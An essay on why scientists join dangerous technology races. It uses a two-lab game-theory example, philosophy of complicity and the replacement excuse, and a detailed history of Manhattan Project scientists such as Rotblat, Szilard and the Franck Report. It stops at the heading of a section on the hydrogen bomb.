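# Why scientists and engineers join dangerous technology races despite their stated ethics

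## What race logic claims, and when taking part is complicity

Scientists and engineers have often helped build technologies they thought were dangerous, and cited a rival as the reason. In the 1940s, physicists who feared the atomic bomb built one because they were more afraid that Germany would get it first. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable AI models, signed a statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies went on building more capable models.

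Hypocrisy may explain such behaviour in some cases. But a person can consistently believe that a technology may be catastrophic and that she ought to help build it, if she also holds certain beliefs about the others building it. A technology race is a contest in which each side hurries to build a technology because it expects a large loss if another side has it first. Race logic, the reasoning that leads people to join such a contest, holds that they must build the dangerous technology quickly because someone worse or less careful will otherwise build it first. Whether this reasoning is sound is a separate question from whether the people who act on it share the blame for the result. Philosophers have written about the second question mostly with other cases in mind.

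### Five premises

Spelled out, race logic needs all of the following to be true:

1. A rival is racing.
2. The rival could win.
3. The rival's winning would be worse than ours.
4. Our work changes who wins.
5. No agreement can stop both sides.

These are claims of fact or forecast, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true. If the rival is not racing, the race is a mistake, like the American effort around 1960 to close a missile gap that did not exist. If the rival is racing but cannot win, there is time to be careful. If our work does not affect who wins, it adds danger without any benefit.

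People who use race logic seldom state all five. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten advised its author, who was worried about AI, to boost AI research by people who shared that worry, because a side that is far ahead has room to slow down and work on safety. This is a fair statement of the case for racing, but it assumes that the extra research lengthens the lead. If the research also spurs rivals on, or leaks to them, the lead stays short and everyone reaches the technology sooner.

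### Two labs

A hypothetical example shows how careful people can end up in a race that harms them all. Two labs are developing the same powerful technology. Each values winning at 100, tying at 70, losing at 40 and a disaster, which would strike both, at 0. The chance of disaster is 5% if both labs hold back for safety, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. If there is no disaster, a lab that races beats one that holds back, and labs that make the same choice tie. The expected value of each outcome is its value without a disaster multiplied by the chance of avoiding one.

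| Our choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.95 × 70 = 66.5 | 0.80 × 40 = 32 |
| Race | 0.80 × 100 = 80 | 0.60 × 70 = 42 |

If its rival holds back, a lab gets 80 by racing and 66.5 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 42 by racing and 32 by holding back. So each lab races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 42 when they could have had 66.5 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both labs race knowing that they are running a 40% risk of disaster.

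If the chance of disaster with a single racer rises from 20% to 35% and nothing else changes, the value of racing alone falls to 65 and that of holding back alone to 26. Holding back is now the better response to a rival that holds back, by 66.5 to 65, but racing is still the better response to a rival that races, by 42 to 26. Neither lab would gain by cheating on an agreement to hold back, but a lab does better to hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than about 91% likely to do the same. If the risk with two racers also rises, from 40% to 65%, racing together is worth only 24.5, less than the 26 from holding back alone, so a lab should hold back even if it is certain that its rival is racing.

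Whether labs race also depends on the value they put on losing. If the risks are the same as in the original example, but each lab thinks somewhat better of the other and values losing at 60, holding back alone is worth 48, compared with 42 from racing together. A lab that sees its rival racing should therefore hold back. This means that an exaggerated idea of the rival's wickedness can be enough to cause a race.

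All these figures cover only the labs' own gains and losses. People outside the labs would suffer the same disaster but have much less to gain from either lab's victory, so a choice that is rational for a lab may still wrong everyone else.

### Racing, and having a reason to race

Two labs working flat out look the same in every version of the example, whether their incentives drive them to it, as in the original, or each is making a mistake by its own standards, as in the version with the highest risks. Katja Grace, a researcher who writes for AI Impacts, makes this distinction in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) in response to people who treat the speed of AI companies as proof of an arms race. She writes that chess champions may play chess aggressively, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament. She also describes cities that each haul a wooden horse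 through the gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. The fact that its neighbours are doing the same is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse.

The distinction matters because, as Grace notes, people use the race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others and giving up on agreement, since they presume that the other players will never stop. Both justifications hold only if the incentives really do reward speed, and the fact that other people are hurrying does not establish that.

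Whether AI companies benefit from moving fast was already in doubt in 2019, when Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They treat safety as a collective action problem, in which each company would prefer that all of them be careful but fears being the only one that is. They analyse cases in which the first company gains at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that being first may not bring one. Later companies can use the leader's research for free, and they know more about the market and the rules. The race may also have no finishing line, in which case companies would have to keep working to stay ahead.

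Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each matches a number in the two-lab example. Labs are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other (the 91%), when they share a large gain from restraint (the 66.5), when a lab loses little if its restraint goes unreturned (the 32), when it gains little by racing against a cautious rival (the 80), and when racing together is bad for everyone (the 42). Cooperation therefore depends on more than a rival's character, and anything that changes these numbers can give both sides a reason to stop racing.

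### What makes someone complicit

Race logic is about what a lab or a country should do. The scientists, engineers and researchers who do the work rarely make that choice. Their question is whether they are complicit in a wrong that other people direct. Complicity means sharing moral responsibility for a wrong by knowingly contributing to it, even when others carry it out.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, treat people as complicit when they make a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who jointly commit a wrong are more than complicit, because each is a co-principal and bears full responsibility. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as someone who pardons a wrong that is entirely in the past, are less than complicit.

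How far a contributor is to blame depends on knowledge, contribution and shared purpose. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply Lepora and Goodin's model to fertility doctors whose clinics push unproven treatments. Such a doctor is complicit only if she acts voluntarily and knows, or is at fault for not knowing, what her work contributes to and that something is wrong with it. She can be complicit without sharing the clinic's purpose, though sharing it makes her complicity worse.

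The web article *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the same idea as a formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R stands for responsibility, which combines voluntariness with knowledge. B is the badness of the main wrong, C the size and closeness of the contribution, and S the degree of shared purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula shows that blame requires responsibility and not shared purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an R of zero and so bears no blame. An engineer who dislikes her lab's aims and works there for the interesting problems has an S of zero, but the whole first term still counts toward her blame.

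Much then depends on a person's role in the work. Compartmentalisation, a secrecy rule under which each worker learns only what the immediate task requires, lowers R, though not for a worker who could have guessed the rest but preferred not to. The article classes a researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm as a contributor to later misuse, but consultants who fit a biometric database to an oppressive regime's needs as co-principals. By that standard, the senior designers of a weapon, who take the plan as their own, may also be co-principals rather than accomplices.

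Lepora and Goodin require a contribution that is at least potentially causal, but the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz (2000) does not. He bases complicity on a participatory intention, the intention to do my part in something we do together. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that he rejects the common-sense assumptions that I answer for a harm only if I made a difference to it and could have controlled it, because he thinks both let the members of large groups off too easily. His example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden, in which so many crews took part that no single crew was necessary or sufficient for the firestorm. Under his principle, each crew is still accountable for the whole raid, "independently of the actual difference I make".

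Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, goes further and drops the requirement of intention, so that knowing participation is enough for complicity. This would remove another excuse for employees of a large laboratory, who could no longer say that they never shared the lab's goal.

Stanbury and colleagues distinguish being to blame to some extent, which complicity always involves, from being to blame all things considered, so nothing said so far condemns anyone. A complicit person is obliged to challenge the practice, reduce her part in it, or at least state her part openly and defend it. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong may be the lesser evil, but insist that a lesser evil is still an evil. The five premises may justify taking part if all of them hold. If any one fails, the person is still complicit and no longer has that justification.

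### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Many people accused of complicity answer with the replacement excuse, that someone else would do the work if they didn't. Governments use it as well as employees. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then British prime minister, said that if Britain closed its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* opens with this remark.

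The standard philosophical treatment is a 1975 essay by Jonathan Glover, cited here in its Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). It begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but adds, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find this argument hard to answer, although most of us do not take it seriously, since a hired killer could say the same.

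MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the strongest form of the argument. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. By the same reasoning, an altruist who becomes an engineer at an oil company is responsible only for emissions beyond those her replacement would have caused, and there may be none. MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them inefficiently, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Few people think he should have left the job to someone more eager to do it.

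A researcher's departure makes no difference only if an equally capable substitute is available at once and would do the same work, and if the departure influences nobody else. In a race, the supply of such substitutes is doubtful. A post left empty for six months delays the work, which matters when speed decides the outcome. An employer who offers one researcher many times the usual salary evidently does not consider the next candidate her equal.

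Glover concentrates on how a refusal affects other people. A scientist who takes the weapons job lends it some of his standing among colleagues. If he turns it down on principle, he slightly improves the moral climate of his profession and can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Small acts can also start what Glover calls spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others do it. But Glover thinks an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might weigh these effects and still reasonably take the job.

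The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway also conflicts with race logic. A researcher who joins a lab to help the better side win must believe that her work makes a difference. If an equally good substitute would take her place, the lab would go just as fast without her, and helping it win would be no reason to join. If she does make the lab faster, she adds to the danger that comes with speed, and she cannot take credit for the speed without accepting responsibility for the danger. Someone who works only on safety may avoid this problem, provided that her work does not also speed up the lab.

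Many philosophers would reject the excuse even if a perfect substitute really were waiting, because responsibility for what people do together is not limited to the difference each person makes. Lawson imagines three attackers who each stab a victim, where any two of the wounds would have killed. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died without his blow. If that clears one attacker, it clears all three, which would mean that nobody killed the victim. *An ethical defense of safer supply* describes a simpler case, in which a man who sells a gun to a murderer is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere.

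Glover uses a story to rebut a related excuse, that one's own share is too small to count. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has hurt nobody, but the village is as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. A lab of several hundred people, each of whom brings a dangerous system forward by an hour or two, is in much the same position.

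Derek Parfit appealed to what people do together in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together do harm. Parfit (1988) withdrew the claim in *What We Together Do*, writing "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He now held that a person deciding what to do should consider the possible effects of her own act, each multiplied by its probability. Petersson (2004) seeks a middle position in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, suggesting that an act may be wrong because it tends to cause the harm, even where the harm would have happened anyway.

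Even Parfit's later view excuses participants less than it seems to, because nobody in a race knows for certain that someone else would take their place. Say that one resignation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning one of two racing labs towards caution. In the original version of the two-lab example, that turn would cut the risk of disaster from 40% to 20%, so the resignation lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points. If the disaster would kill a million people, the resignation saves 200 lives on average. But if the lab that slows down is the more careful of the two, the resignation also makes the less careful lab more likely to win.

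### How people stop applying their own standards

People do not always check whether an argument persuades them because it is correct or because it is comforting. The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people find this kind of comfort. He used the term "moral disengagement" for the mental steps by which people stop applying their moral standards to their own conduct, and he described eight forms.

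| Form | What the person does | An example at work |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as service to a worthy end | "We are building this to protect democracy." |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a mild name | A weapons team writes "collateral effects" for dead civilians. |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the conduct beside something worse | "At least we test ours before release." |
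| Displacement of responsibility | Puts the decision on an authority | "The director signed it off. I ran the numbers." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the decision over many people | "Four hundred of us worked on it." |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Avoids or plays down the results | "Nobody has shown that it will hurt anyone." |
| Dehumanisation | Thinks of those harmed as less than people | Analysts call the people on their screens "tracks". |
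| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims or the other side at fault | "They started this. We had no choice." |

The replacement excuse is closest to the disregard of consequences, since it denies that one's own act has any. Psychologists have run experiments on how well this excuse works. People can draw several excuses from race logic at once: the end is worthy, the rival is worse, and the other side started it.

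Several of the remarks in the table could be true. The director may have made the decision, and the rival may skip its tests. Bandura's list describes how people avoid feeling guilty, but it doesn't settle whether they did anything wrong in a given case. The premises of race logic offer a rough way to tell. Someone who builds a dangerous technology only because a rival is racing should be anxious to know whether the rival still is, and should at least reconsider staying when she learns that it has stopped.

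## The atomic bomb: why nearly everyone stayed after Germany dropped out

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, with a British contingent, that built the first atomic bombs. Its laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed them. Most of the project's leading scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany never had more than a modest research programme, and it surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. Yet as far as historians know, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos on moral grounds.

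### Why they joined

German scientists were the first to split the uranium nucleus, in 1938, and physicists elsewhere soon saw that a chain reaction of these splits might make a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay by Haydn Belfield, recounts how Szilard then joined Albert Einstein in writing to President Roosevelt in August 1939 to urge an American programme. Szilard helped bring about the first chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Afterwards he shook hands with Enrico Fermi, who had led the work, and told him it would go down as a black day in human history.

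Fear of Hitler explains why scientists joined the bomb project despite their stated ethics. Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, writes that Szilard, Fermi, Hans Bethe, Victor Weisskopf, James Franck and other refugees from Europe all joined because Germany had first-rate physicists who presumably understood what fission could do.

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, took longer than most to decide. He saw the possibility of a bomb early in 1939 and at first tried to forget it, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease", as The Independent quotes him. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he describes taking his rough calculations to his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, that August. Wertenstein found no errors and said that he would not do such work himself, but that Rotblat must follow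 his own conscience. Rotblat returned to England just before Germany invaded Poland. The speed of the conquest persuaded him to ask James Chadwick, his superior in Liverpool, to let him start on the bomb.

By then he had worked out a justification, which the web page *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005) quotes from his 1985 essay. He reasoned that the Allies needed a bomb so that they could threaten to retaliate if Germany used one. He never imagined that they would use it themselves, even against the Germans.

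Some physicists who hated the Nazis just as much stayed out. According to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*, Max Born and Lise Meitner refused any part in the wartime bomb. Isidor Rabi turned down the post of associate director at Los Alamos, though he later visited and gave advice. *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012) reports that Rabi disliked bombing and that his wife did not want to move. But his main reason was that he was developing radar, and he thought the Allies could lose the war without it. He shared his colleagues' fear of Germany but disagreed with them about which work would help defeat it.

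### When Germany stopped, and who knew

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943 if they knew what the Americans knew. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans were as clever as the Americans and had started earlier.

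In the same month, the German leadership decided against a full bomb programme. Belfield gives three reasons. Officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Arms factories needed the raw materials and workers. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German project, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Wellerstein adds that the Germans thought it very unlikely that the Americans or anyone else would succeed. They continued small-scale reactor research but came nowhere close to a weapon, according to *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, Reed's (2025) review of a recent history.

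So the race was mistaken from about the time the Americans began to spend heavily on it. The Allies learned this in stages, which Wellerstein dates from wartime documents. The entry for Rotblat comes from his own account and a later official history.

| Date | What someone on the Allied side concluded | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1943 | The German programme is going nowhere | British intelligence, which told the Manhattan Project's intelligence staff |
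| January 1944 | German use of an atomic weapon is unlikely, but the question is still open | General Leslie Groves, the army head of the project |
| June 1944 | The race with Germany belongs to the past | Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and a few members of Congress |
| October or November 1944 | The Germans are not working on a bomb | Chadwick, who told Rotblat |
| Late November 1944 | Germany has no bomb and will not have one soon | Alsos, the Allied mission that searched captured German laboratories, and Groves |
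| Spring 1945 | No serious doubt remains | Alsos and Groves |

Groves argued in January 1944 that he could not disregard the possibility of a German bomb until every report suggesting one had been explained. Because it is hard to prove that a secret programme does not exist, this standard could keep the project going almost indefinitely. It also did not take into account the downsides of continuing.

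It is less clear what the scientists at Los Alamos could have known. Lamperti writes that nobody shared the Alsos findings with them, though the conclusion became generally understood. According to Wellerstein, they seem to have realised by the end of 1944 that Germany would not be the target. Other testimony points to a later date. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist whose team first isolated plutonium, told Makhijani that in 1944 they certainly expected to use the bomb on Germany, and Bethe said he believed this until the surrender. A group of Chicago scientists wrote in June 1945 that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the European war. A scientist at Los Alamos in December 1944 had good grounds to suspect that Germany would not be the target, and by the second week of May 1945 everyone knew it.

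### How Rotblat left

Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944 and soon began to doubt that he should be there. He saw how many people and how much money the Americans needed, and how far they still were from a bomb, and inferred that Germany, with a war on its own territory, could hardly be doing better. Any of his colleagues could have made the same inference. He stayed because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut, according to a passage quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*.

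In March 1944 Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living, and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. At the time thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the 1985 essay, Rotblat calls this a betrayal of an ally. He gave several accounts of the dinner decades later, and they differ on whether Groves called subduing the Soviets one purpose of the project or the whole purpose. His talks with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw an arms race between East and West, increased his unease.

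The decisive news came from Chadwick, who was by then in Washington heading the British scientists and heard intelligence that others did not. Rotblat insisted in the 1989 interview that Chadwick told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb, though the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* puts the conversation in November. The earlier date is plausible even though Alsos had not yet reported, because British intelligence had reached the same conclusion a year earlier. In Jeremy Bernstein's 2005 account in The New York Review of Books, Rotblat told him that this news, and not Groves's remark, made him decide to go.

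Chadwick disagreed with Rotblat, warning that his departure would cause a lot of unpleasantness with the Americans and that his release had to come from the intelligence staff. When Chadwick raised the matter with Captain Peer de Silva, the security chief, de Silva showed him a thick file that made Rotblat out to be a spy. According to the file, Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been visiting a woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules, for what he described as a purely altruistic purpose. The agents had invented conversations to go with the visits, and Rotblat used the dates they gave to show that some of the meetings could not have taken place.

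De Silva admitted that the file was worthless. He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, and security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he did, according to Bernstein's account. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on the cover story that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. This was partly true. He learned in 1945 that the Nazis had murdered her at the Belzec camp, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* recounts.

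His colleagues gave him a farewell party. He left Los Alamos on 8 December, stayed some days with the Chadwicks in Washington, and put a box of research notes and letters on the train to New York, but the box did not arrive. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He had also promised to have no further contact with his former colleagues, so the news of Hiroshima surprised him.

A refusal can influence other people, as Jonathan Glover argued, but only if they hear about it. The physicist Robert Wilson, who led a division at Los Alamos, wrote long afterwards that he would have expected at least one among hundreds of scientists to leave, unaware that one had.

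### The reasons people gave, and the people who gave none

In 1985 Rotblat listed the reasons that others had given him for staying. The most common was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and would join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others meant to wait until the end of the war with Japan because they believed the bomb would save many American lives. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. Rotblat regarded all of these people as scientists with a social conscience, and thought that together they were a minority. Most scientists, he wrote, were content to let others decide how to use their work, which Bandura would have called displacement of responsibility.

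Rotblat could not discuss his decision with colleagues after announcing it, so he pieced this list together from earlier and much later conversations. People who explain themselves years later may give reasons they never consciously had. Two physicists who spoke for themselves gave different accounts. According to *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002), Richard Feynman, who had been a young theorist at Los Alamos, told the BBC shortly before his death that in the race against the clock he forgot to think about why he had joined. Wilson said that nobody slowed down after the German surrender. "I'd like to have stopped," he recalled, and he could not understand why he hadn't, except that stopping was "not in the air".

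Wilson's case is puzzling because he had been one of the few to raise the subject. In 1944 he took the lead in organising meetings at Los Alamos on what the bomb would mean for civilisation. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's scientific director, came to most of them and, by Lamperti's account, argued that the work should go on even after Germany's defeat, because the world had to see the bomb's danger before it would find ways to control it. Yet Wilson later wrote that in 1945 he had never thought of reconsidering his own part, and that no friend of his had raised the idea. Either he had forgotten some of the discussion, or he had talked about the project's future without connecting it to his own.

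Rotblat's list also leaves out people who were still afraid of Germany. If Bethe and the Chicago scientists remembered correctly, many still had their original reason for working on the bomb at the end of 1944 and lost it only in May 1945, when the bomb was nearly ready.

### Pace and secrecy

Los Alamos and Chicago were part of the same project, and their scientists kept much the same secrets and had joined with much the same fears. In early 1945, scientists at Los Alamos were still struggling to make the plutonium bomb work, and few people there questioned whether to continue. Those at Chicago had largely finished their main tasks and began to hold seminars on the future of atomic energy. Byers points to this difference in pace, though it is probably not the whole explanation, since Chicago also had two determined organisers, Szilard and Franck. But it fits what Feynman said about himself,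 and it suggests that a deadline can suppress doubts without anyone having to argue against them.

Groves's policy of compartmentalisation kept people from discussing the purpose of the work. Oppenheimer persuaded him to let scientists talk fairly freely about physics inside Los Alamos, because the bomb could not be built otherwise. That freedom did not extend to targets. In May 1943 a committee of senior officials, including Groves, discussed where to use the first bomb and favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. They reasoned that if the bomb failed to go off, the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from it. In April 1945 Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Bethe was amazed when, in 1995, Makhijani showed him the record of the 1943 meeting.

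Groves may have made the history sound neater than it was. The 1943 meeting was speculative, and Wellerstein sees some signs that Roosevelt might have used a bomb on Germany if one had been ready early in 1945. Wellerstein describes a gradual shift from a bomb meant to deter Germany to one meant for a first strike on a country that had no bomb. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, had told the president in 1943 that the project's emphasis would change if Japan were the target. Nobody asked the scientists whether they accepted that change. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the Alsos search, told the major Groves had sent with him that now they wouldn't have to use their own bomb. The major replied that if they had such a weapon, they were going to use it.

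Officials had their own reasons to finish the bomb. James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that a failed project would face relentless investigation. That same month, Groves told the under-secretary of war that backing away from using the bomb would damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. His note of the meeting, which Byers quotes, records that they agreed Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not the need to go ahead.

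Isolation made it harder for anyone below them to object. Staff at Los Alamos lived behind a guarded fence and needed permission to leave, and agents followed at least one of them for months. The army ordered the Chicago scientists to meet only in twos and threes, but they got around this. There is weaker evidence that loyalty to the team held people back. Chadwick's warning to Rotblat shows that leaving could look like a breach between allies, and Wilson's remark about the air suggests that people took their cue from those around them, but neither man named loyalty as a reason.

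### The protests of 1945

The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, recommended on 1 June 1945 that the United States use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The organised protests all came after this recommendation.

James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, chaired a committee of seven at the Chicago laboratory that included Szilard and Seaborg. *The "Franck Report"* (1945), dated 11 June and written mostly by committee member Eugene Rabinowitch, advised against a surprise attack on Japan. It asked the government to show the bomb to representatives of the Allied nations on a desert or barren island, and to use it on Japan afterwards only with their approval and that of the American public, perhaps after an ultimatum. The committee argued that no country could keep the secret for more than a few years, and that only an international agreement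 with real inspection could prevent an arms race. It thought other countries would hardly trust America to propose such an agreement if America was the first to use the bomb and did so without warning.

The report also argued that even if such an agreement was hopeless and a race inevitable, America should delay the start as long as possible to lengthen its lead, and so should not reveal that the bomb worked. It estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949, with much help from spies.

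Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says that an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that Franck and his colleagues had not considered the lives the bomb might save, although they had argued that the loss of trust might outweigh those lives. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report.

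Its proposal did reach the committee's Scientific Panel, made up of Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and the physicist Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June the panel replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that Franck's group wanted a demonstration to the Allies to make arms control possible, while the panel considered only whether one would make Japan surrender. They doubt that a night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have brought surrender, since few officials would have seen the flash and the explosion would have left no lasting damage to inspect. They think that flattening a forest near Tokyo might have worked as well as destroying two distant cities, but nobody can know.

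Szilard then tried a petition. His first version, dated 3 July, asked the president to rule out using atomic bombs in that phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures in Chicago. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945) says he rewrote it to win wider support. The version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Its signers wrote that they had once feared a German atomic attack, but that Germany's defeat had ended this danger.

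Seventy people signed the petition, including Szilard, Eugene Wigner (a future Nobel laureate) and Walter Bartky (an assistant director of the laboratory), but twenty were research assistants or had "junior" in their job titles. About a dozen worked in biology or health. Szilard and J. J. Nickson, a doctor, were the only members of Franck's committee who signed. Another 67 people signed a petition at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium site in Tennessee.

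Szilard admitted to colleagues at the other sites, in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, that the chance of influencing events might be small, but he wanted scientists to go on record anyway. He wrote that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though protest could have cost those Germans their lives, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows that Groves was asking Szilard's former employer in Oxford about him the same day. The Army later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" in its files and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, though the lists do not prove it. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima, according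 to the museum's page on the *Szilard Petition*.

In July, Compton also had Farrington Daniels, by then the laboratory's director, poll the Chicago scientists. According to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), Daniels asked about 250 people and 150 answered. He reported the votes to Compton in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945).

| Option, in brief | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
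| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Hold an experimental demonstration in public, but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

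Nearly three-quarters chose one of the two options that offered Japan a demonstration and a second chance to surrender, which was quite different from what the government did. But the most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was vague and could mean a blast over empty land or an attack on a naval base. Even at Chicago, where protest was strongest, 131 of the 150 accepted full military use, either immediately or if Japan still refused to surrender, and only 19 voted to withhold the bomb.

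None of the five options was to stop work, and neither the Franck Report nor the petition called for that. By the summer of 1945, the scientists were arguing about what to do with a bomb they assumed they would finish.

### Does the case for joining cover staying?

In 1940 a physicist knew that German scientists had discovered fission, that Germany still had some of the best physicists in the world, and that Hitler would use any weapon he had. Nobody could rely on an agreement with him. Even if a German bomb was unlikely, a German monopoly would have been so terrible that it was reasonable to guard against it. Lamperti thinks, with hindsight, that the Allies would have done better never to build the bomb. But he cannot see how anyone could have justified holding back in 1940 or 1941, and it is unfair to blame people for not knowing then what historians know now.

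This is a good defence of joining, even for some time after June 1942, since the Germans did not announce their decision. It is a weaker defence of the people in charge. Compton raised the alarm without evidence, in a memo that also served his wish to speed up his own programme, though he did ask for better intelligence. Groves set up a dedicated intelligence group only in late 1943, more than a year after the Americans had moved from research to production. If they had looked harder in 1942, they might have learned sooner that Germany had dropped out.

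The justification that scientists had to build the bomb before Germany did weakened through 1944 and failed when Germany surrendered in May 1945. Secrecy rules could hide other relevant facts from scientists at Los Alamos, but not the surrender. The scientists also knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb, so anyone who stayed needed a reason other than a race against the Axis.

The war with Japan gave scientists another reason to stay. The invasion was due to begin on 1 November 1945 and was expected to cause enormous losses, and a scientist could honestly believe that the bomb would prevent it. Many historians now give more weight to the Soviet attack of August 1945 in explaining Japan's surrender, and an American survey in 1946 concluded that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the bomb or an invasion. Holding these later judgments against people who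 stayed to end the war would be as unfair as blaming those who joined in 1940 for not knowing German plans.

A new race with the Soviet Union offered another reason to stay, although by Belfield's account the Soviet Union had no serious bomb programme during the war, and the Franck committee had explained why using the bomb would speed that race up. Belfield also suggests that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since no country would easily have justified the expense in peacetime. The estimate is speculative, but if it is even half right, the scientists' fear of a German bomb helped to start the arms race with the Soviet Union.

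So a scientist could have had a defensible reason to stay in May 1945, but Wilson and Feynman said they had not thought about whether to stay. The hindsight objection does little to excuse them, because they had the evidence and did not look at it. It is a better defense of people who weighed the evidence they had and judged wrongly.

Rotblat was slow to judge the scientists who stayed, perhaps because he had stayed for most of a year himself after he began to have doubts. He wrote in 1985 that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave differently if the same situation arose.

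## The hydrogen bomb: opposing a weapon and then building it

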